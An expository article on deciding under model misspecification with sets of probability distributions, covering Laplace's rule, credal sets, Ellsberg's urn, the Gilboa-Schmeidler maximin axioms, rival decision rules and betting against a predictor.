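# Robust decisions when every model may be wrong: acting on a set of probability distributions

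## Why one probability model can fail, and what a set of models is

Robust decision theory deals with choices in which the probabilities are in doubt. Standard decision theory asks a decision-maker to adopt one probability model and pick the option with the best average result under it. This works when the model is right, and usually well enough when it is nearly right. But when the model is wrong, more data may fail to correct it, and the decision-maker can stay confidently mistaken for as long as the process runs. One remedy is to use a set of models instead of one, and to choose the option whose worst average result across the set is best. Statisticians, economists, engineers and learning theorists have each developed their own version of this approach.

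### The terms of the standard theory

A probability distribution assigns every possible outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The expectation of a quantity is its average weighted by those numbers. A bet that pays f(ω) when the outcome is ω has the expectation E_p(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω) under the distribution p, in the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). For example, a ticket that pays 10 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise has an expectation of 2.5. Utility measures how good an outcome is. Loss measures how bad it is and equals utility with the sign reversed.

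A model here is a probability distribution over outcomes, or a rule that gives one for each action. Many problems involve a series of actions, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for each history of actions and observations. Someone who does not know which model is right can assign probabilities to several candidates before seeing any data, and these probabilities are called the prior. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards the candidates that made the observed data more likely, which gives the posterior. Regret is how far a policy falls short of a stated benchmark, usually the result that someone who knew the right hypothesis could have achieved.

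A learning problem is realizable when the true process is among the hypotheses the learner considers, and misspecified when it is not. The merging-of-opinions theorem of Blackwell and Dubins gives a strong guarantee for realizable problems but does not apply to misspecified ones. If the prior gives the true process any positive probability (a "grain of truth"), the learner's predictions come to match the true probabilities under the policy it follows, though it may stay wrong about what would have happened under another policy.

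### Laplace's rule on three coins

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to a theory of learning agents called infra-Bayesianism, illustrates the difference with coin flips. A learner watches an endless sequence of flips and assumes that they are independent, that the coin has one fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely at the start. Those assumptions lead to Laplace's rule of succession:

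probability that the next flip is heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2).

If the coin has a fixed bias, the problem is realizable, and by the law of large numbers the forecast converges to the true bias. If heads and tails strictly alternate, no fixed bias describes the sequence, but the forecast converges to 1/2, the best approximation the learner's hypotheses allow. This result is tolerable, although the learner ends up giving roughly even odds on each toss of a perfectly predictable sequence.

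Now let the runs double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on.

| Flips so far | Heads so far | Forecast for heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 2/5 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 6/9 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 6/17 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 22/33 | 32 tails |

The forecast is exactly 2/3 at the end of every run of heads, and its values at the ends of the runs of tails approach 1/3. It never converges, because the running share of heads never does. Worse, the learner keeps growing more certain. After 2,047 flips, its posterior for the bias is centred on 2/3 with a standard deviation of about 0.01, but the next 2,048 flips are all tails.

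How much this hurts depends on the decision. Someone who bets only on the first flip of each new run, always on the side the forecast favors, loses every bet after the opening flip. Someone who bets on every flip at even stakes does rather well, because the forecast favors the wrong side for only about the first third of each long run. So a misspecified model can be harmless for one use and ruinous for another, and we can't tell which from its average accuracy.

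### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

The coin examples also illustrate three kinds of uncertainty that everyday language doesn't distinguish. If a coin's bias is known, there is only risk, because the model is right and only the outcome is uncertain. If the bias is unknown, there is also ambiguity, because any model on a known list may apply and we have no probabilities for the models. Laplace's learner removes the ambiguity by assuming all biases are equally likely, which turns it back into risk. The doubling runs are a case of misspecification, because no model on the list describes them.

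Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), define ambiguity as doubt about the prior over a family of models, and misspecification as doubt about the likelihoods, the probabilities that each model gives to the data. In the coin example, the problem was the assumption of independent flips with a fixed bias. The prior mattered little, because almost any other spread over the biases would have led to nearly the same forecasts after enough flips. But that reasoning applies to problems with a single unknown number. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group (2021) cites a 1986 result of Diaconis and Freedman, that arbitrary details of the prior matter a great deal in high-dimensional problems, as a warning that small inaccuracies can carry through to later decisions.

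People seem to treat the three kinds of uncertainty differently. *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 125 students at Bocconi University bet on the colour of a card, for 20 euros or nothing. One kind of deck held either 25% or 75% black cards, with equal probability. Another held one of the same two mixtures with unknown probability, which adds ambiguity. A further kind was likely to hold one of the two mixtures but might hold some other, undisclosed one, which adds misspecification. (Other decks used mixtures of 0% and 100%.) On average the students would give up 8.4% of their expected payoff to avoid the ambiguity, and another 5.3% to avoid the misspecification. Follow-up experiments with risk professionals and with an online sample supported the distinction. The usual laboratory urn, made famous by Daniel Ellsberg, cannot show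 the effect of misspecification, because an urn with N balls of two colours has exactly N + 1 possible compositions and the subject knows them all. These experiments do not settle whether it is wise to give up payoff to avoid ambiguity or misspecification.

### Why the truth is usually missing from the list

A learner cannot avoid misspecification by considering every environment. No-free-lunch theorems rule out a prior that treats all environments as equally possible, or even one that treats them all as possible, so every learner starts from a smaller class of hypotheses.

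Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, argued in an interview with Filan (2021) that that class could not contain an exact description of the world. A learner has to compute with each of its hypotheses, so each hypothesis must take less computation than the learner does. The physical world contains the learner, so a full description of the world is at least as complex as the learner. Therefore, no hypothesis the learner can use is a full description. Kosoy says that Bayesian agents hold a dogmatic belief in a world of low computational complexity, meaning that they give this false claim probability one.

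A single probability model is even harder to get right when the world contains other agents. No one can tell a person what she will do next and be certain of being right, because she may do the opposite. Similarly, two agents cannot have perfect models of each other, because each would then contain a perfect model of itself. In the founding text, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, conclude that the realizable setting is usually only a toy model.

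A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* raised the good objection that a learner can sometimes find out which hypothesis is true without simulating it. Suppose that an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of its largest fully connected group or the size of its largest group with no connections. Both are very hard to compute in general, but one query is enough to distinguish them. If the learner submits a network of n points that are all connected to each other, the answer is n in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply was that the example works but such cases are contrived. For an open-ended world, the learner would need a class of hypotheses that somebody can write down, that it can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe, and it is hard to believe that any class meets all three conditions.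 The reply seems right about open-ended worlds, but it has little bearing on a shuffled deck or a well-made die, where one distribution may be as close to the truth as anybody needs.

The traditional fallback is to use the best approximation within the class, as Laplace's learner does with the alternating coin. Statistical learning theory has firm results of this sort for prediction. Diffractor and Vanessa found few such results for agents whose actions affect what they observe. Even for passive Bayesian inference, the best result they found assumes that the process is ergodic, which means roughly that it settles into a stable pattern in the long run, and the doubling coin never does. Statisticians have long accepted that their models are simplifications, and the useful question for them is which errors matter. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues,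 2025) quotes George Box on this point: "It is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad."

### Sets of distributions

A learner that can't trust any single distribution can use a set of distributions instead. For example, if an urn holds only red and black balls, the probability r of drawing red determines the whole distribution, so a set of distributions can be written as a set of numbers between 0 and 1. A learner that knows only that at most a quarter of the balls are red can represent this by the interval [0, 1/4].

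That interval is a credal set, meaning a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. A closed set contains all its limit points. The values of r strictly between 0 and 1 do not form a closed set, because they get arbitrarily close to 0 and 1 but include neither. A convex set contains every mixture of its members. Drawing from a mixture of two distributions means choosing one of them by lottery and then drawing from it. The union of [0, 1/4] and [3/4, 1] is closed but not convex, because an even mixture of r = 1/4 and r = 3/4 is r = 1/2, which lies in the gap.

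The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a person who suspends judgement between two distributions should leave open every potential resolution of the conflict, including all mixtures (weighted averages) of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* says his reasons are not very clearly spelled out, and notes that a mixture can destroy an independence on which both distributions agree. Two flips of a coin are independent if its bias is known to be 0.9, and also if it is known to be 0.1. But when the two cases are mixed, a first head becomes strong evidence for a second. Convexity, the requirement that the set contain all such mixtures, is therefore a substantive assumption about belief. It does not affect the worst-case rule, because a bet's expectation under a mixture is an average of its expectations under the original distributions and so can never fall below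 the lowest of them.

Filan asked Kosoy why one shouldn't average over the set and go back to a single distribution. She answered with an example about an infinite sequence of bits. One hypothesis is that every other bit is zero, with no claim about the bits in between. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution that makes the specified bits zero with certainty, and the remaining bits may follow a pattern that no computer could produce. Averaging over the set produces definite predictions about the remaining bits, which the learner has no grounds for. Similarly, in the urn example, a uniform average over [0, 1/4] reduces to the single claim that r = 1/8. A credal set can still be wrong, and if half the balls are red, then [0, 1/4] is as false as 1/8. But it is much easier to make a true statement about one aspect of the world than about all of it.

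Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are by the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. With finitely many outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome. For the urn, it is the difference between the two values of r. Switching from one distribution to the other changes a bet's expected payoff by at most this distance times the gap between the bet's highest and lowest payoffs.

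### Choosing by the worst case

The worst-case expectation of an option is its smallest expected gain, or largest expected loss, over the set. The worst-case rule picks the option with the best worst-case expectation. It is usually called maximin for gains and minimax for losses. Here are three options for someone who knows only that r lies in [0, 1/4].

| Option | Pays if red | Pays if black | Expectation at r = 1/8 | Worst-case expectation |
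|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ticket | 24 | 0 | 3 | 0, at r = 0 |
| Black ticket | 0 | 3 | 2.625 | 2.25, at r = 1/4 |
| Cash | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2, at every r |

A person who averages the set to r = 1/8 takes the red ticket, while the worst-case rule selects the black one. The worst distribution depends on the ticket. For the red ticket it is an urn with no red balls, and for the black ticket it is an urn in which a quarter of the balls are red. Because [0, 1/4] is closed, it contains both extremes, so some distribution in the set attains the minimum. With infinite futures, guaranteeing this requires a further condition, compactness.

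Caution can lower the average payoff. If r is 1/4, the red ticket is worth 6 on average and the black ticket only 2.25, so the cautious chooser has a regret of 3.75 against someone who knew the composition. The choice also depends on the size of the set. If the set covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, the worst case for either ticket is zero, and only the cash guarantees anything. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that if the set of possible misspecifications is too large, little of value can be said about the decision. In the coin example, a learner who allowed every probability from 0 to 1 on every flip would never be wrong about the doubling runs, but would also never have a reason to bet on them. Most of the practical work is choosing a set that is wide enough to contain the truth and narrow enough to guide a choice.

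### Where the idea came from

The economist Frank Knight separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), and economists still speak of Knightian uncertainty where others say ambiguity. John Maynard Keynes argued in the same year that some probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs cannot even be compared. Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory of 1950 provided the maximin criterion. It also assumed that the correct model is on the decision-maker's list, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues criticize. From 1974 onwards, Levi built an account of rational belief on convex sets of distributions. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the worst-case rule in 1989. Two years later, Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* gathered the scattered results into a general theory and established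 "imprecise probabilities" as the field's name. Kosoy says she knew this literature only vaguely when she began to apply sets of distributions to learning agents.

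## Ellsberg's urn: choosing by the worst distribution in a set

An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody will draw one ball, and each of the four tickets on offer pays $100 or nothing, depending on the ball's color. Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that many reasonable people neither follow the standard theory in situations like this nor wish to.

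Let b be the probability of drawing black, which can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. There are only two outcomes, so we can give winning $100 a utility of 1 and winning nothing a utility of 0. A ticket's expected utility is then its probability of winning, whatever the buyer's attitude to risk.

| Ticket | Chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | b | 0, at b = 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3, at b = 2/3 |
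| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked chose the red ticket over the black one, and the black-or-yellow ticket over the red-or-yellow one. No single distribution fits both choices, because the first requires b to be below 1/3, and the second requires 1 − b to be below 2/3, which puts b above 1/3. The worst-case rule yields both choices because it compares each ticket's lowest chance of winning. That chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and 2/3 for black-or-yellow and 1/3 for red-or-yellow. The least favourable urn depends on the ticket, with no black balls for the black ticket and no yellow balls for the red-or-yellow ticket, so the two choices don't have to fit the same distribution.

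The choices break an axiom that Leonard Savage had used in 1954 to derive a single subjective probability distribution from a person's preferences. His sure-thing principle holds that if two bets pay the same amount on some event, their ranking should not depend on that amount. The red and black tickets both pay nothing on yellow, and raising that payment to $100 on both turns them into the second pair. So anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Ellsberg put such bets to the leading theorists of the day. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu obeyed the axiom, but Savage broke it and, by Ellsberg's account, stuck to his choices after thinking them over.

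### What people choose in experiments

Ellsberg questioned colleagues and paid nobody. Many laboratories have since run the bets for money, and Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022), who followed his design very closely, saw very similar choices. *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2014) surveyed 40 experiments on two-colour and three-colour urns. The share of subjects who were ambiguity averse, meaning that they favoured the known chance, ranged from 8% to 93% across experiments, with a mean of 56.6% and a median of 58.5%. The mean was 51.2% in the experiments that checked for a strict preference and so did not count people who were merely breaking a tie.

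Part of the variation may come from distrust. An experimenter who pays out less when subjects lose has a motive to rig the urn. To address this, Charness, Karni and Levin (2012), in *Ambiguity Attitudes*, let 272 students choose their own color. Each envelope held 36 slips, of which between 9 and 14 were red and the rest were an unknown split of blue and green. Of these students, 8.1% were ambiguity averse, 60.2% were neutral, 11.8% preferred the unknown chance, and about a fifth followed no coherent pattern. When the experimenters named the alternative color for another 132 subjects, the averse share rose to about 24%. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, removed the experimenter's advantage in information but kept the ambiguity, and subjects then preferred the ambiguous bet.

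But distrust can't be the whole explanation. Oechssler and Roomets had their subjects hammer nails into a board that became the back of a machine, which bounced rubber balls into black and white bins. The bins they landed in determined the numbers of blue and yellow marbles in the urn, so nobody in the room could have known the mixture in advance. Each subject made a single choice, for 6 euros, between green (9 or 11 of the 30 marbles) and one assigned color. Around 40% were still ambiguity averse, about the same share as in a control group where people had set the mixture. Roughly 25% chose the ambiguous color when the odds seemed to favor green. Assigning the color also matters because a subject who is free to pick blue or yellow can choose between them at random, which gives her a known chance of winning and removes the ambiguity.

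Ambiguity aversion also depends on the size of the known chance. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, varied the proportion of red cards in a deck to find the point at which each subject became indifferent between the known and unknown bets. The principle of insufficient reason, which treats black and white as equally likely, fitted the choices best. Ambiguity aversion was a secondary effect, though they had expected it to dominate. The worst-case rule, applied to the set of all possible decks, fitted no better than assuming that subjects answered at random. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, tested more than 500 people, each under one condition, and found the usual aversion for gains with a chance near one half. For losses, and for gains with a chance near one tenth, people were neutral or preferred the ambiguous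 bet.

Roughly half of subjects in the classic setting show Ellsberg's pattern, but the worst-case rule describes people in general poorly. The case for using the rule therefore depends on whether its principles are good.

### The axioms behind the rule

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, journal article 1989) identified exactly which principles of choice are together equivalent to the worst-case rule. Its framework has states, here the three colors, and acts, which assign to each state a lottery with stated odds. A ticket is an act whose lotteries are trivial, since each color brings either the prize or nothing for certain. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state.

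Acts can be mixed state by state. An even mixture of the black and yellow tickets gives a half chance of the prize if the ball is black, a half chance if it is yellow, and no chance if it is red. Its overall chance of winning is half of 2/3, or 1/3, for any value of b.

Four of the six axioms are ordinary:

- Weak order: the person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is still better than g, and some other mixture of them is worse than g.
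- Monotonicity: an act whose lottery is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- Non-degeneracy: at least one act is strictly better than another.

The fifth, certainty independence, weakens the standard theory's independence axiom, which requires that if f is better than g, mixing both with any third act in the same proportion leaves the order unchanged. Ellsberg's choosers violate the standard axiom. They prefer red to black, but the order flips when each is mixed evenly with the yellow ticket. Red with yellow wins with probability (1 − b)/2, which may be as low as 1/6, while black with yellow wins with probability 1/3 whatever b is. The yellow ticket hedges the black one but not the red one. Certainty independence requires an unchanged order only when the third act is constant, because a constant act cannot hedge anything. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that people can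 picture a mixture with a constant more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary act, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences.

The sixth is uncertainty aversion. If a person is indifferent between f and g, then any mixture of the two is at least as good as either. The black and yellow tickets illustrate this: each has a worst case of 0, but their even mixture has a worst case of 1/3. This is the most open to dispute of the six, because it assumes that people like to hedge, and the subjects who preferred ambiguous bets do not.

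None of these axioms mentions a set of distributions or a worst case. Yet a person satisfies the five axioms other than non-degeneracy exactly when there are a utility function u and a credal set C such that she weakly prefers f to g if and only if

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[u(g)].

The utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Only the uniqueness of C requires non-degeneracy, because a person who is indifferent among all acts reveals nothing about her beliefs. The members of C are finitely additive: the probabilities of finitely many disjoint events add up, but those of infinitely many need not, a distinction that doesn't matter here because the urn has only three colors.

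### Why the axioms produce a set

The proof turns preferences into a valuation and then shows that every valuation of the right shape is a minimum of expectations. Among constant acts, certainty independence is just standard independence, so the classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern supplies the utility function u. Continuity and monotonicity then guarantee that each act is exactly as good as some constant act, whose utility serves as the act's value. That value depends only on the act's utility profile x, the list of its utilities in each state. Call it I(x). The axioms give it four properties:

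- It is monotone: raising x in any state never lowers I(x).
- It is positively homogeneous: I(tx) = t I(x) for any t ≥ 0. This comes from mixing with a constant lottery of utility zero.
- It respects added constants: I(x + c) = I(x) + c. This comes from mixing with other constants.
- It is superadditive: I(x + y) ≥ I(x) + I(y). When x and y have equal value, this is uncertainty aversion. When they differ, adding a constant to one of them makes them equal, and the previous property removes the constant again.

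A positively homogeneous, superadditive function is concave. For Ellsberg's urn with the full range of b, the valuation is

I(x) = (1/3) x_red + (2/3) min(x_black, x_yellow).

The graph of this function has two flat pieces that meet along a ridge where x_black = x_yellow. On one piece, I(x) is the expectation under the distribution (1/3, 2/3, 0) over red, black and yellow, which corresponds to an urn with no yellow balls. On the other, it is the expectation under (1/3, 0, 2/3), which corresponds to an urn with no black balls. The credal set is the line segment between these two distributions.

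The general proof shows that such a flat surface exists at every profile. A profile y with I(y) > 0 can be rescaled so that I(y) = 1. The convex set D₁ contains all profiles worth more than 1. The convex set D₂ contains every profile that lies below the constant 1 in each state, every profile that lies below y in each state, and all mixtures of these. No profile in D₂ is worth more than 1, because each lies below some mixture of y and the constant 1 that, by the second and third properties, is worth exactly 1. So the two sets do not overlap, and the separating-hyperplane theorem gives a linear function that is at least 1 on D₁ and at most 1 on D₂.

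This linear function is the expectation under a probability distribution P. It equals 1 at the constant 1, because that constant belongs to D₂ and is also a limit of profiles in D₁. It also gives every event E a nonnegative weight. The profile that pays 1 outside E and 0 on E lies in D₂, so the complement of E has weight at most 1, which leaves at least 0 for E. The separation also implies that E_P(x) ≥ I(x) for every profile x, with equality at y. C is the closed convex hull of the distributions obtained by repeating this construction at each profile, and I is the minimum expectation over C.

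Conversely, any minimum of expectations over a credal set has the four properties, and the set can be recovered from the valuation I as all distributions P with E_P(x) ≥ I(x) for every x. A hyperplane argument again shows that the set is unique. If one set contained a distribution that another lacked, some bet would have a lower worst-case expectation under the first, so the two sets would rank that bet differently against a suitable constant. Knowing only the lowest probability of each event is not enough to recover the set, because, as Gilboa and Schmeidler point out, one credal set can be a proper subset of another with the same lowest probability for every event. Recovering it requires the values of bets with many different payoffs. If homogeneity fails but concavity and the other properties hold, a similar argument gives a minimum of expectation plus a penalty that varies with the distribution,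 which is the form used to penalize distance from a reference model.

### Seven rivals on the same urn

Other decision rules treat the urn differently. The table's entries for the smooth rule are based on the square root described below, with b equally likely to be 0 or 2/3.

| Rule | Red or black? | Red-or-yellow or black-or-yellow? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, full range | Red, 1/3 to 0 | Black-or-yellow, 2/3 to 1/3 |
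| Savage, b = 1/3 | Tie | Tie |
| Levi's E-admissibility | Either | Either |
| Walley's maximality | Either | Either |
| Bewley's incomplete preferences | No ranking | No ranking |
| Hurwicz, weight h on the best case | Red if h < 1/2 | Black-or-yellow if h < 1/2 |
| Smooth ambiguity | Red, 0.58 to 0.41 | Black-or-yellow, 0.82 to 0.79 |
| Minimax regret | Tie | Tie |

Savage's single prior has a better defense than the table suggests. The statistician Howard Raiffa proposed combining the bets in 1961. Under package A, a fair coin decides between the red ticket (heads) and the black-or-yellow ticket (tails). Under package B, it decides between the black ticket (heads) and the red-or-yellow ticket (tails). An Ellsberg chooser strictly prefers each part of A to the corresponding part of B. This is odd, because the packages are identical as wholes: each wins with probability 1/2 whatever color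 is drawn. The worst-case rule does count the packages as equal, because the two tickets in B hedge each other, but under that rule one can't judge a package part by part. The same feature causes trouble when a person learns something about the ball halfway through. An objection to Savage is that the prior b = 1/3 rests only on symmetry and treats sixty balls of unknown color exactly like thirty black and thirty yellow.

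Levi, Walley and Truman Bewley all keep the set of distributions and give up a complete ranking of options. Levi's E-admissibility permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Walley's maximality permits any option that no single alternative beats under every distribution. In Bewley's theory, a person prefers one option to another only if every distribution agrees, and otherwise stays with whatever she already has, so someone holding either the black or the red ticket would keep it. All three avoid deriving a preference from ignorance, and Bewley's ranking fully satisfies the standard independence axiom, but they often leave the choice unsettled. Levi therefore added a second test, under which a chooser may compare worst cases among the options that pass the first. Applied to each pair of tickets, the two tests together reproduce Ellsberg's pattern.

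Levi's and Walley's rules can disagree when there is a third option. Suppose the chooser can take the black ticket, the yellow ticket, or a ticket with a known 25% chance of the prize. Whatever b is, either black or yellow has a chance of at least 1/3, so the 25% ticket is never the best and Levi's E-admissibility excludes it. Walley's maximality permits it, because neither color beats it for every b. The worst-case rule selects it even though it is never the best, because the other two tickets have worst cases of 0. If the chooser may also take the even mixture of black and yellow, which is worth 1/3 for every b, the worst-case rule picks the mixture and maximality drops the 25% ticket.

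Leonid Hurwicz's rule values an option at h times its best expectation plus (1 − h) times its worst. It can describe both people who avoid unknown odds and people who seek them, because h above 1/2 reverses Ellsberg's pattern. On this urn, a chooser with h below 1/2 makes the same choices as a worst-case chooser who restricts b to the interval from 2h/3 to 2(1 − h)/3. This equivalence depends on the set being symmetric about its centre. Binmore and colleagues tested the rule and found little support for any h except values around 1/2, where it agrees with the principle of insufficient reason.

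The smooth ambiguity model of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005) assigns a probability to each possible urn. It computes a ticket's expected utility under each urn, applies a concave function to the results, and averages them using those probabilities. If the function is the square root, the red ticket scores √(1/3), or 0.58, and the black ticket scores half of √(2/3), or 0.41. A more sharply curved function brings the choices closer to those of the worst-case rule. The model separates what a person believes from how much she dislikes ambiguity, and it takes every possible urn into account. But it requires a probability for each urn, which she had no basis for assigning in the first place.

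Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available under the same distribution and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The red ticket falls short of black by 1/3 if there are no yellow balls, and black falls short of red by 1/3 if there are no black ones. The second pair ties in the same way. Binmore and colleagues remark in a footnote that in their experiment this rule makes the same predictions as maximin. But the predictions differ when regret is calculated from expected winnings. Minimax regret then switches at a 1/3 chance of red in both pairs, as insufficient reason does, so the choices that favored insufficient reason favored minimax regret just as much. The rule's advantage is that it counts missed opportunities, which the worst-case rule ignores. Its weakness is that adding an irrelevant option can change how it ranks the others. If a yellow ticket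 is offered alongside red and black, black's largest regret rises to 2/3 while red's stays at 1/3, which breaks the tie in favor of red.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

With the full range of b, a person following the worst-case rule would choose a known 1% chance of winning over the black ticket, which might win two times in three. Few people would do that, and as advice it looks absurd. The usual reply is that the problem is the set, not the rule. The theorem derives C from a person's choices, so C need not contain every urn that the instructions allow. If she is indifferent between the black ticket and a known 20% chance, the lowest probability of black in her set is 0.2. Any interval for b with 1/3 strictly inside it yields Ellsberg's pattern. The interval from 0.30 to 0.37 is enough, and someone who uses it would choose the black ticket over the 1% chance.

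Ellsberg's own proposal fits this reply. He described people who act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates, without expecting the worst. His formula gives weight ρ to the expectation under a best estimate and 1 − ρ to the worst case. If the best estimate is b = 1/3, the formula is equivalent to applying the worst-case rule with b between ρ/3 and (2 − ρ)/3. When ρ = 1/4, b ranges from 1/12 to 7/12.

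A smaller set also limits how much expected payoff the rule can lose through caution. If the rule picks f over g, then under any distribution in the set, f's expectation falls short of g's by at most the gap between g's highest and lowest expectations over the set. For the black ticket, that gap is 2/3 with the full range and 0.07 with the narrow interval. But people's sets can be wide. In the main experiment by Charness and colleagues, most of the 22 ambiguity-averse students bet on red even when only 9 of the 36 slips were red, so their lowest probability for either other color was at most 1/4, whereas an even split would give 3/8.

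The reply refutes the claim that the rule is inherently extreme, but it changes what the set means. If a person knows only that the urn holds between 0 and 60 black balls but acts on the interval from 0.30 to 0.37, she excludes urns she knows are possible. Her set reflects her temperament as well as her information, so two people with the same evidence can hold different sets without either being mistaken. Shrinking the set also cannot produce a preference for ambiguity, because even the smallest set, a single distribution, only makes a person neutral toward ambiguity. The theory therefore still does not account for the subjects who preferred the unknown color.

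Gilboa and Schmeidler also offered a second reading, in which C is the set of distributions possible in a statistical problem and the theorem supports Wald's minimax criterion. On that reading, the chooser can remove a distribution from C only if evidence rules out the corresponding urn. If she still finds the rule's advice too cautious, she needs a different rule.

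## Betting against an opponent who can predict the bet

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a predictor that knows how the bettor will bet and chooses the question accordingly. This is a harder opponent than Ellsberg's urn, whose contents don't change in response to the ticket a person picks. The example supports the worst-case rule, but how strongly depends on whether the bettor can toss a coin in private.

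### Two questions and a predictor

The answers to two yes-no questions are independent, and each is yes with probability 1/2. The predictor knows both answers and how the bettor would respond to either question. It asks one question, and the bettor can bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse. A correct bet wins 1.1, a wrong one loses 1, and refusing pays 0.

Bob is a Bayesian with a single joint distribution over the answers and the predictor's choice of question. He assumes that this choice is independent of his bet. Let q be his probability that the answer to the chosen question is yes. Betting yes is then worth 1.1q − (1 − q) = 2.1q − 1, and betting no is worth 1.1 − 2.1q. The two values add up to 0.1 for any q, so the better bet is always worth at least 0.05. If Bob suspects that the predictor prefers questions whose answer is no, he just bets no. As long as q doesn't depend on his bet, he never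 has a reason to refuse.

Suppose Bob would bet yes on either question. The predictor can then do the following.

| True answers | Probability | Question the predictor asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 1/4 | Either | +1.1 |
| Yes to the first only | 1/4 | The second | −1 |
| Yes to the second only | 1/4 | The first | −1 |
| No to both | 1/4 | Either | −1 |

His average result is 1.1/4 − 3/4 = −0.475. Any other pair of fixed answers gives the same average, because each pair is right on both questions with probability 1/4.

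Ingrid uses the worst-case rule. Her credal set contains every joint distribution that gives each row of the table probability 1/4, with no constraint on how the predictor chooses the question. The strategy in the table is in this set, so betting yes on both questions has a worst-case expectation of −0.475. Betting on only one question is slightly worse, at −0.5, because the predictor can ask that question exactly when Ingrid would get it wrong. Refusing is worth 0 under every distribution, so she refuses.

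The example is usually called a Dutch book, but strictly, a Dutch book is a set of bets that loses whatever happens. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, for instance, someone sells a $1 ticket on a logical truth for less than $1 and is certain to lose the difference. Bob loses only on average, since he wins a quarter of the time. But over 100 independent rounds he would need at least 48 wins to come out ahead, and the chance of that is less than one in a million.

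In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) built a similar trap for causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it would cause, and then made the loss certain. A buyer may take one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The day before, a seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. A buyer who follows causal decision theory reasons that his choice cannot change what is in the boxes. He knows at least one is full, because the seller predicted he would take at most one, so he must give at least one box a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. He expects to gain at least $0.50 from that box after paying for it, so he buys. But whichever box he buys has only a 1/4 probability of being full, so he loses $0.25 on average.

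The seller can turn this into a sure loss by offering on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer foresees that he would buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays, even though he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. One objection is that a bookmaker in a true Dutch book should know no more than the bettor. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes without the seller ever looking inside.

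### A coin the predictor cannot foresee

Now suppose the bettor tosses a fair coin after hearing the question, bets yes on heads and no on tails, and the predictor cannot foresee the toss. She is right with probability 1/2 whichever question she faces and whatever its answer, so her bet is worth 1.1/2 − 1/2 = 0.05 against every strategy the predictor has. Even under the worst-case rule, betting this way is better than refusing. The example therefore supports refusal only if the predictor can also foresee the toss.

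The predictor can make betting unprofitable without predicting the coin very well. Suppose it guesses the bettor's answer to each question correctly with probability s. In three quarters of rounds, at least one guessed answer is false, and the predictor asks that question. The bettor then wins only if the guess was mistaken, with probability 1 − s. In the other quarter, both guessed answers are true, and she wins with probability s. Her chance of winning is therefore 3/4 − s/2, so betting is worth 0.575 − 1.05s. This is 0.05 when s = 1/2 and falls to zero at about s = 0.55.

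People who choose without a coin are often more predictable than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. They also point out that anyone with a deterministic program's source code can predict it perfectly. The seller can profit from any edge over guessing by adjusting the amount of money in the boxes. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) will attract the buyer and lose him money on average.

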